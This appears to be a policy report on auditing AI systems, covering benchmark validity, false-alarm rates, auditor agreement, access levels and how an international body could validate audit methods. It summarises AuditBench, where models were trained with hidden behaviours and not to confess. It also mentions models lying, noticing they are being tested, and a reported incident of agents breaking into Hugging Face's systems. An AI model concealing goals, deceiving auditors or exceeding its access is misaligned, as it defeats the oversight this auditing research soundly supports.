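The cheapest audits use a set of questions, often called a benchmark. The auditor puts the same questions to every system and scores the answers, which makes it easy to compare systems and repeat the test. A high score shows that a system can answer such questions under the test conditions, but a low score is harder to interpret because better prompting might have produced better answers.

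Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, can prove that a failure is possible by producing it once. If the testers find no failures, the system may be safe, or they may have lacked skill or time.

An auditor who suspects discrimination can compare outcomes across groups. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average results, ignoring the sign. If a hiring program recommends 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, the gap is six percentage points. The gap doesn't show why the outcomes differ. The men and women might have different qualifications, or the program might penalise something unrelated to the job.

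Some auditors inspect a model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. They might train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany lying. Inspection can reveal things that can't be seen in the answers, but the auditor still has to show that the pattern indicates lying.

Auditors need company records and interviews to find out whether staff ignored a warning or stored a model carelessly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors use such material to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are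 not yet feasible. Records can establish that a company has a safeguard and that its staff followed the procedure, but testing is needed to find out whether the safeguard would stop a determined attacker.

An audit of a model can also miss faults that arise when developers connect it to other software. Davis and colleagues compare such faults with those behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had integrated updated control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Davis and colleagues also cite a survey in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

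### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The "construct" is the quality of interest, such as reasoning ability or harmlessness. Researchers can't measure such qualities directly, as they can height, so they look for indirect evidence.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that psychologists have used since the 1950s. A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same ability. For example, models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on others. It has discriminant validity if its scores follow tests of different abilities less closely. A simple statistical model treats each score as

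score = (weight × hidden ability) + error

where the weight is how strongly the test reflects the ability. Suppose scores on a biology test followed scores on reading comprehension as closely as they followed other biology tests. The test might then be measuring how well models read. Agreement between tests is also not enough if they share a weakness, as several question-and-answer tests of dangerous biology might.

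The largest review of benchmark validity so far, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many designers do not check whether their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

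Bean and colleagues give an example of how a convenient source of questions can distort a result. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam. Students sit the exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

The review assessed only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if the paper doesn't demonstrate it. But all 445 papers had passed peer review at leading conferences, so an assessment body can't assume that a test from a peer-reviewed paper measures what it is supposed to measure.

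### When the audit's own software is wrong

Auditors can check a benchmark by editing its questions. A model's score should stay about the same when only the wording changes, but its answer should change when a change in meaning alters the right answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small open models, using 200 questions from each benchmark. They then published the faults they found in their own software, sorted into five kinds.

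| Kind of failure | What happened | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that change nothing | On two benchmarks, a program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program never used the new labels | The model seems unaffected by changes in format |
| Misread answers | A program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The score partly measures the program that reads the answers |
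| Unfaithful scoring | On a test of stereotypes, the program counted the stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 99% looks like fairness but means the opposite |
| Broken error margins | The analysis treated each question and its edited version as unrelated | The stated uncertainty is unreliable |
| Misinterpreted measure | A model's answers did not change when the question named a different social group | The model may be fair, or the test may not work |

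The misread answers closely resemble the scoring bug in the invented biology test. Li and colleagues also introduced a new bug while fixing an old one. The new bug produced believable results, and they noticed it only when they looked at the raw numbers behind individual scores.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of Li and colleagues' checks, but none could have, because the team had not fully implemented two of the checks. The study shows that such failures happen, but one team's experience with two models isn't enough to establish how common they are. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of the faults they find, including how much each one changed the results.

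### How many alarms are false?

Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that a method flags. Specificity is the share of sound systems that it correctly leaves alone.

sensitivity = faulty systems flagged ÷ all faulty systems

specificity = sound systems not flagged ÷ all sound systems

Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 systems, of which 50 are faulty, using a method with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The method would catch 40 of the faulty systems and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 sound ones.

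| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged systems, about 30%, have the fault. A regulator who banned every flagged system would ban 95 sound ones. This share depends on how common the fault is. If 500 of the 1,000 systems were faulty, the same method would flag 400 faulty systems and 50 sound ones, so 89% of the flagged systems would have the fault.

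The method can still be useful. Of the 865 systems it cleared, only ten (about 1%) are faulty, compared with 5% of all the systems. The regulator could also give the 135 flagged systems a second test with the same accuracy. If the two tests made their errors independently, about three-quarters of the systems that failed both would be faulty.

To measure specificity, researchers need to include sound systems in the trial and tell the auditor that some cases may be sound. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows how much this matters. In its experiments, an AI auditor examined the work of chains of AI agents. Some chains contained a planted defect, and the researchers told the auditor that a defect might or might not exist.

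The auditor reported a defect in 42.1% of the defective cases from chains that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and 40.4% of those from chains that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It raised almost no false alarms in 7,996 sound cases where no agent had raised one. But where an agent had already raised a false alarm, the auditor also reported a defect in 34.6% of the GPT cases and 74.7% of the Claude cases. In an earlier run, the instructions wrongly stated that somebody had introduced a defect, and the auditor reported one in 62.3% (GPT) and 83.3% (Claude) of the sound cases where no agent had raised an alarm.

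The same auditor could therefore claim a specificity of nearly 100% or of about 25%, depending on what it was told beforehand. A published specificity means little unless the auditor also describes the cases and the instructions.

### Searching for planted faults

In a blind trial of an audit method, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Such trials are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again.

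Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One model quietly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

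With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that did not. When one tool altered the model's internal state to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3%. Models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

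The way the researchers planted the fault affected the results as much as the tools did. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, and they used two methods to discourage the models from confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested audit tools only on the easiest group would be far too confident in them.

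These percentages are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit would find a real fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training. A stronger investigator might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, and an auditor allowed only one answer would probably do worse than one allowed ten. Every model in the main trial had a planted fault, so the trial measured sensitivity but not specificity. Adding models with no planted fault would show how often the agent wrongly reports one.

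### Would another team reach the same verdict?

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent uses of a method give the same result. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two teams agree, but this can be high even when a method is unreliable. Suppose two teams audit the same systems, each flags 10% of them, and they agree on 85%. If each team had flagged its 10% at random, both would have flagged 1% of the systems (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have cleared 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance.

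Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the two teams' 0.17 is poor. Each team flags 100 of the 1,000 systems, but only 25 appear on both lists. By comparison, pairs of expert reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study scored 0.524 on a closely related measure when they examined the same 46 papers.

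Agreement between auditors is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates the effect for a company that audits its own AI system with a second AI system from the same family. It calculates that the second system adds at most a 5.9% chance of finding and reporting a fault that the first one missed. This figure depends on the paper's assumptions, including that an internal team reports only 60% of the faults it catches.

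National AI institutes have tested reliability more directly. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public benchmarks on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

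| Institute | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

When the institutes compared their code and the model's answers, they traced the gap in mathematics scores to how their programs read the answers and how long an answer they allowed. On the reading test, the teams had deliberately used different methods. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. The highest and lowest scores differed by almost ten percentage points, although all three teams tested the same model on the same benchmark.

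Singapore's corrected score closely matches the others, but the teams had debugged their code together by then. Their original results are better evidence of what would happen if three auditors worked separately. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the network has since completed guidance on making evaluations comparable, including the settings for producing answers and the criteria for scoring them.

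The network's two later exercises divided the work differently. The second tested safeguards in ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026), and the third tested AI agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some other members ran their own tests, but many mainly translated tasks and judged answers. This kind of joint testing covers more languages, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than three separate teams running the same test.

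The exercise on agents tested whether AI systems can replace human scorers. In one part, two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Two other models and human scorers then judged whether each agent had acted safely. One AI judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless.

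Human verdicts were not a perfect standard either. Seah and colleagues report that people sometimes disagreed about the same behaviour, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the scoring errors had the least control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues point out that the network has no Indian member and that Kenya, which supplied the Kiswahili expertise and ten new fraud tasks, has no documented role in running the models.

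### What does a clean record prove?

Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once and warned against reading much into small differences. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Small samples are even more misleading when an auditor finds no failures.

Suppose an auditor asks a model for dangerous advice 300 times and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If people made a million such requests, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 dangerous answers.

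If *n* trials produce no failures, an auditor can rule out failure rates above about 3 ÷ *n*. The auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out rates above one in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the 300 trials might provide little more evidence than 30, and the limit would then be nearly 10%. An attacker will also keep trying until something works, rather than choose questions at random. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, some agents remarked that their surroundings were simulated.

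### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor with black-box access can send questions to a system and see its answers. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internals. Two papers from 2024 set out what became the main positions on how much access auditors should have. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more than black-box access because access to the internals lets them design stronger attacks, look for the causes of a behaviour, and retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

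*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. It also stressed that an auditor can easily repeat the questions and use the same method on systems with very different designs, and that the company takes less risk than it would by opening up the model. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access may be necessary for every audit but insufficient for some.

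Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) tested the argument experimentally. They simulated three audits and trained probes to carry them out, varying each probe's size, its access to the model, and the number of questions and answers it had. Because they knew the correct answers, they could measure how much each resource helped.

In one audit, the probes estimated the demographic parity gap of small programs that sort cases into two classes. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the programs' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the program's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting more of them.

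Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In another audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the program's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. Probes that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. Scores improved as the probes saw more of the program's internal calculations.

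The third audit looked for lies by four large language models. Probes given 3,000 replies but no internals scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 of probes given only 100 replies and one layer of internals. Probes given both 3,000 replies and one layer scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so a company might be able to give auditors most of what they need without giving them access to the whole model.

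However, the probes had been trained on models that had been told to lie. On other kinds of lies, the score of probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. On one kind, the score was close to chance for two of the models. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have detected the instruction to lie. If so, the probes lacked construct validity, and more access or data can make this problem worse by fitting the probe more closely to the wrong signal.

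A regulator could use such experiments to decide what access each kind of audit needs. A company that refuses access to its model's internals might offer more queries instead for a fairness audit, but no number of queries would have exposed the cheating developer in the simulation. The exact figures should not become rules yet, because two of the three audits used very small programs, and the value of access to internals differed even among the four language models.

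Auditors who have access to AI models may not control that access. Adan and colleagues studied five African projects that measured what AI models can do, most of which relied on temporary grants or computing credits. None of the five documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to a pre-release version. Their findings could inform users but came too late to influence decisions to release the models.

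Outside investigators also had limited access when they examined the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers were not allowed to query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

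## What could an international body do for audit methods?

A regulator who wants to know whether an audit method works has to search the research literature or trust whoever is selling the method. An international body could summarise the evidence on methods, review particular methods and endorse the sound ones, check the auditors who use them, or audit AI systems itself. Each successive role would give the body more influence and give more people a reason to accuse it of taking sides.

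| Role | What the body would publish | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise evidence | How often each kind of audit misses known faults | Researchers whose methods did badly |
| Endorse methods | A list of methods that suit a stated purpose | Firms whose methods are not on the list |
| Check auditors | Findings about named auditing organisations | Those organisations, and governments that license them |
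| Audit systems | Verdicts on named products | AI companies and their home governments |

### Summarising the evidence

An international body could collect trials of audit methods and summarise what each kind of audit can detect. This fits the UN Panel's mandate to synthesise existing research, and it would require no access to companies and no legal powers. But the body could only summarise existing trials, of which there are few.

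Governments have begun to agree on good practice. The network of AI institutes that ran the joint tests is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and its members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it published eight points of consensus, which appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, match the test conditions to that purpose, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should also look for errors, state their uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

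The members did not settle what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether every evaluation needs an explicit theory of how what it measures could lead to harm.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's first guidance document, followed in July. It advises evaluators to score every model's answers by the same criteria, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model when they want to find out the most it can do. If a program does the scoring, evaluators should compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This check would reveal leniency like that of the AI judges in the Network's exercise on agents.

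The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that somebody else has designed. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. An auditor could use it to run the invented company's biology questions properly, but not to decide what a low score means. AISI reports that the members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

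The Network's membership also limits how neutral it can seem. The American standards agency NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its AI centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China does not belong to the Network. A Chinese regulator would have reason to prefer a summary from a body with wider membership, even if the technical advice were the same.

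The IPIE approached audits more broadly. After nine months of deliberation, its panel of 16 experts found in *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) that current audits rarely involve independent auditors, provide enough evidence or account for global effects. The press release that announced the framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists four main features: independent and qualified auditors, full access to models and data, attention to effects in different parts of the world, and public findings. The panel wanted audits to cover the whole supply chain, from the mining of rare earths to the development of models. These changes would strengthen the auditor's position, but an independent auditor with full access can still use a test that misses the fault.

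### Comparing risk models

A risk model traces the steps from an AI capability to real harm and estimates how likely each step is. It can connect a test score to the question a government cares about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who expected the field to need several risk models instead of one official version. Participants liked the example of the IPCC, which synthesises results from models built by separate groups.

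Suppose two teams estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers. Both expect 200 attempts a year and $5 million in damage from each success. One team thinks 10% of attempts succeed and the other thinks 2%, so their totals are $100 million and $20 million. An assessor who compares the models can see that the whole disagreement comes from the success rate, and can ask for an experiment to narrow it. The teams might still agree on which safeguard would help most, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

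Two models can also produce similar results because they share a mistake. Most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of two steps, independence gives a 25% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if the same AI ability determines whether both steps succeed, the chance could be as high as 50%. Two teams that assumed independence would both calculate 25%. An international body should therefore ask each team to publish its assumptions, and encourage some teams to start from different ones.

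No one can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against a record of past ones, either. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing its estimates with the results of trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They also warn that many risk models cover only a fraction of the ways harm could occur, so their totals may be too low.

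The workshop's participants worried that governments and companies would pressure a body like the IPCC to play down the risks. The body could give them less to bargain over by publishing each model's result and explaining why the results differ, rather than negotiating a single number.

### How the OECD validates a chemical test

Regulators often want a plainer answer than a summary can give about whether a method is good enough for a particular purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation, has long answered this question for tests of whether chemicals are dangerous. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) requires a test to be reliable and relevant. A relevant test correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest, so relevance is close to construct validity. The usual route has five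 steps.

1. The developer defines the test, including what it measures, how that relates to the harm in question, which results count as positive, and which chemicals it cannot handle.
2. Laboratories try out the procedure and improve it until others can follow the instructions without help.
3. Several laboratories test the same chemicals, whose effects are already known. The organisers label the samples with codes so that nobody can work out the expected answer. They then compare the results between laboratories and with the known effects.
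4. Independent experts review the trial. They must have had no part in developing or validating the test, and no prospect of gaining from the verdict. They receive the full data, including data from unsuccessful studies, and their report describes any disagreement among them.
5. A member country, the European Union or an industry association proposes the test to the OECD. Experts draft a Test Guideline, and national coordinators decide whether to adopt it. The coordinators represent regulators and meet once a year, according to the OECD.

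After adoption, member countries accept each other's data from tests that follow the guideline, so a company need not repeat the test for every market. Each government still decides whether to restrict the chemical.

The trials often reveal unexpected problems. In some, laboratories got different results because plastic equipment from the same manufacturer varied between regions. The American, British and Singaporean AI institutes found a similar problem when their programs read the same model's mathematics answers differently.

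Validation can be slow. To validate a test that uses fish gill cells, five laboratories tested six chemicals, three times each. They finished the experiments in under two years, by 2016, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2021. A test for skin allergies took about three years in all.

### What carries over to AI?

An international body could run a similar trial of an audit method. It would give several auditing teams the same set of models, some with planted faults and some without, without telling them which were which. Each team would follow the same written procedure. The body would calculate how many faults the teams found, how many false alarms they raised and how often they agreed. Outside experts would then review the trial and state which uses of the method the evidence supports.

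The body would need a fairly large set of models. A method that found 16 of 20 planted faults would score 80%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it found 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The 56 models in AuditBench would be a useful start, but the body would have to add models without planted faults.

Under the OECD's 2005 guidance, a test should not depend on equipment or material from a single source. This policy would also suit AI, because many AI evaluations rely on one company's model to score the answers, and the company can change or withdraw that model at any time.

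Other parts of the procedure depend on chemicals staying the same. A chemical that laboratories tested in 2016 was unchanged in 2021, but an AI company may replace its model within months, and faults that an auditor could find in last year's models may be harder to find in this year's. Unlike a chemical, a model can also be trained on published test questions, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Toxicologists can compare a new test with data from animals or people, while AI researchers seldom have comparable data on real harm.

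The body could deal with some of these problems by endorsing a procedure instead of a fixed set of questions. Auditors would write new questions for each audit, and the body would keep its reference models secret. It could also repeat the trial on newer models every six months and withdraw its endorsement if the method began to fail. The OECD already scales repeat reviews to the size of the change in a test, so reviewing a minor revision need not take as long as reviewing a new method. The body would still need evidence from incidents and from trials with people to supply the missing data on real harm.

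The OECD is revising its guidance and expects to finish in 2027, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference programme from a European society for laboratory toxicology. The new version will include clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation. An AI body would need such criteria even more, because it could easily spend its budget on trials of half-finished methods.

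If the body endorsed an audit method, regulators in many countries could rely on a single trial of it, including those that could not afford their own. But an endorsement would have commercial value, so firms that sell audits would lobby for it, and companies might tune their products to pass the endorsed audit. If an endorsed method then missed a fault that caused serious harm, the body would be embarrassed and might be slow to admit the mistake. The body would stay more neutral if it published only a method's error rates for a stated purpose, without endorsing the method.

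### Audits that comply but don't answer the question

Even a sound standard can produce poor audits if its wording lets auditors avoid the difficult parts. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation fits the DNA than another. STRmix is one leading program, and its makers said in March 2025 that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

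A laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it in casework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treated these tests as audits and compared five public reports with ASB 018, an American standard from 2020. All five could pass as compliant, but all fell short of what the standard's writers had wanted.

The standard was meant to get laboratories to find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. Results might become unreliable, for instance, when a sample mixes too many people's DNA. But the five reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They mostly covered tests of the software on its own, although the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample strongly affects the result. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

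Jin and colleagues blame undefined terms and requirements to "address" or "consider" an issue, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing. These gaps can affect trials. In one case, a court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results. In two others, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside limits the laboratories had set, a comparison a court can't make if the laboratory sets no limits. The study covers only five reports and doesn't show that the software gave a wrong answer in any case, but it shows that compliance is weak evidence of a thorough audit.

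New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, has a related weakness. Wright and colleagues, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that companies have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. A company can therefore avoid an audit by concluding that its tool is out of scope, even if the tool is biased and affects who gets a job. Jin and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that an audit can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

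An international body could avoid some of this by writing requirements that an auditor can clearly fail. For example, an auditor can meet the requirement "Consider different prompts" with little more than a sentence in the report, so the body could instead write "Ask each question in five ways and report the worst result", which requires work that an outsider can check. Auditors will reasonably object that fixed rules suit some systems badly. The OECD has a good way to settle such arguments. If its experts cannot agree whether part of a procedure should be compulsory, its guidance advises studying how much that part affects the results.

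The body should also test its standards after auditors start using them. It could give outside experts audit reports that meet the standards and ask them to use each report to answer the question that prompted the audit. If the experts couldn't, the body would need to change the standards.

### Checking the auditors

A careless auditor can misuse a good method, so Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation.

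Such a body could also check what an auditor means by "audited". Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI, and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second level requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company as a whole. Without such labels, a company could use the same terms for a week of testing through its public product and a long investigation inside its offices.

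Inspecting auditors would require staff, access to the auditors' working papers and some power to act on the findings. It would also bring an international body into conflict with national authorities. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how European Union countries designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess some high-risk AI systems. If an international panel declared a notified body incompetent, it would in effect be criticising the government that chose it.

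The panel might not be a fair judge either if it had endorsed the auditor's method, because after a missed fault it would have a motive to blame the auditor instead of the method. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe made a similar point about risk models, saying that an organisation that provides services to developers should not audit them later. To avoid this conflict, one body could endorse methods and another could discipline auditors.

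An international body could take on a more modest version of this role by reviewing published audit reports. It would need no power over auditors, but the reports would have to contain enough information for the body to review them.

### What must an audit disclose?

Many audit reports give little information about the auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on several topics. Reports averaged 1.30 for describing their limitations and 1.25 for describing what they tested, but only 0.35 for the auditor's access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditor was chosen and paid. The scores measure how much the reports disclose, not the quality of the testing, and newer reports may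 be better.

Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a standard form that covers these topics along with the auditors' expertise, the method and any independent review. Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions. Together, the card, the Network's advice, the proposals by Brundage and colleagues and the lessons of the genotyping study suggest a short list of essential disclosures.

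| What the report should state | What an outsider could then judge |
|---|---|
| The question behind the audit, and what the auditor did not examine | Whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence |
| The exact version of the system, the procedure, the scoring rules and the threshold for a pass | Whether another team could repeat the audit |
| The auditor's access, time and computing power | Whether a clean result might come from a shallow search |
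| The auditor's expertise, who chose the auditor and who paid | Whether anyone had a reason to want a particular result |
| How often the method misses known faults and raises false alarms | How much weight a pass or a fail deserves |
| The failures the auditor found, and the limits on use that follow | Whether the audit answered its question |
| Who reviewed the audit, and which changes the company requested | Whether the company could have softened the findings |
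| Which changes to the system would make the findings out of date | Whether the findings still apply |

For many methods, the body would have to list error rates as "unknown". That would still be useful, because a regulator could see which methods most need a trial.

Full openness would sometimes be dangerous. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive test questions on weapons and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. If material is withheld, the report should name the independent reviewer who saw it.

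The last row of the table matters more for AI than for most products. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A company could then no longer advertise an audit of a model it had since retrained. Auditors would occasionally review slow-changing matters in depth, such as how a company is run. They would also do new checks after a major release or incident and use automated tools to monitor the product constantly.

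### Auditing AI systems directly

The most ambitious body would test companies' models itself. It could serve countries without their own AI institute. Companies would not choose or pay it, so it would have less reason to please them. It might also spare companies similar audits by different governments.

Political interest in outside scrutiny grew in late 2026. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according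 to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Independent oversight does not require an international scientific body to carry out the audits itself. To do that, the body would need secure premises, highly paid specialists and either the companies' consent or a legal right of entry. If it relied on consent, it could audit only the companies that agreed. If an American or Chinese model failed an audit, the company's home government might dispute the finding and withdraw its support for the body. The body would also have to judge its own audits in its next report on the state of the science.

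Blind trials of audit methods would not single out any company, but they could affect audits everywhere. If the body found that a widely used method missed a third of planted faults, auditors in every country would have to improve the method or explain why they still used it.

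## Who should review, and how should conflicts of interest be handled?

A body that commissions reviews or runs trials of audit methods needs people who understand the most advanced AI systems. Many of these people work or used to work for the companies that build those systems, or take research money from them. Others depend on a company for computing credits or early access to a model. The body would lose much of the available knowledge if it excluded all these people, but including them may bias its findings or lead the public to suspect bias.

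Research in medicine suggests that the worry about conflicts of interest is justified. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Companies may sponsor studies that are more likely to succeed, but that would not fully explain why the conclusions were more favourable than the results.

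### Interests and opinions

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council's review, and last amended it in 2024. Under the policy (IPCC, 2024), a conflict is a current interest that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strongly held opinion counts as bias, which the IPCC manages by choosing authors with different views.

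By this definition, a scientist who has argued for years that AI could escape human control has a bias, and one who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest. Some cases fall in between. A researcher whose institute depends on grants for studying catastrophic risks would gain if an assessment gave those risks more attention. A researcher with grants for studying discrimination by hiring software would likewise gain from more attention to that problem.

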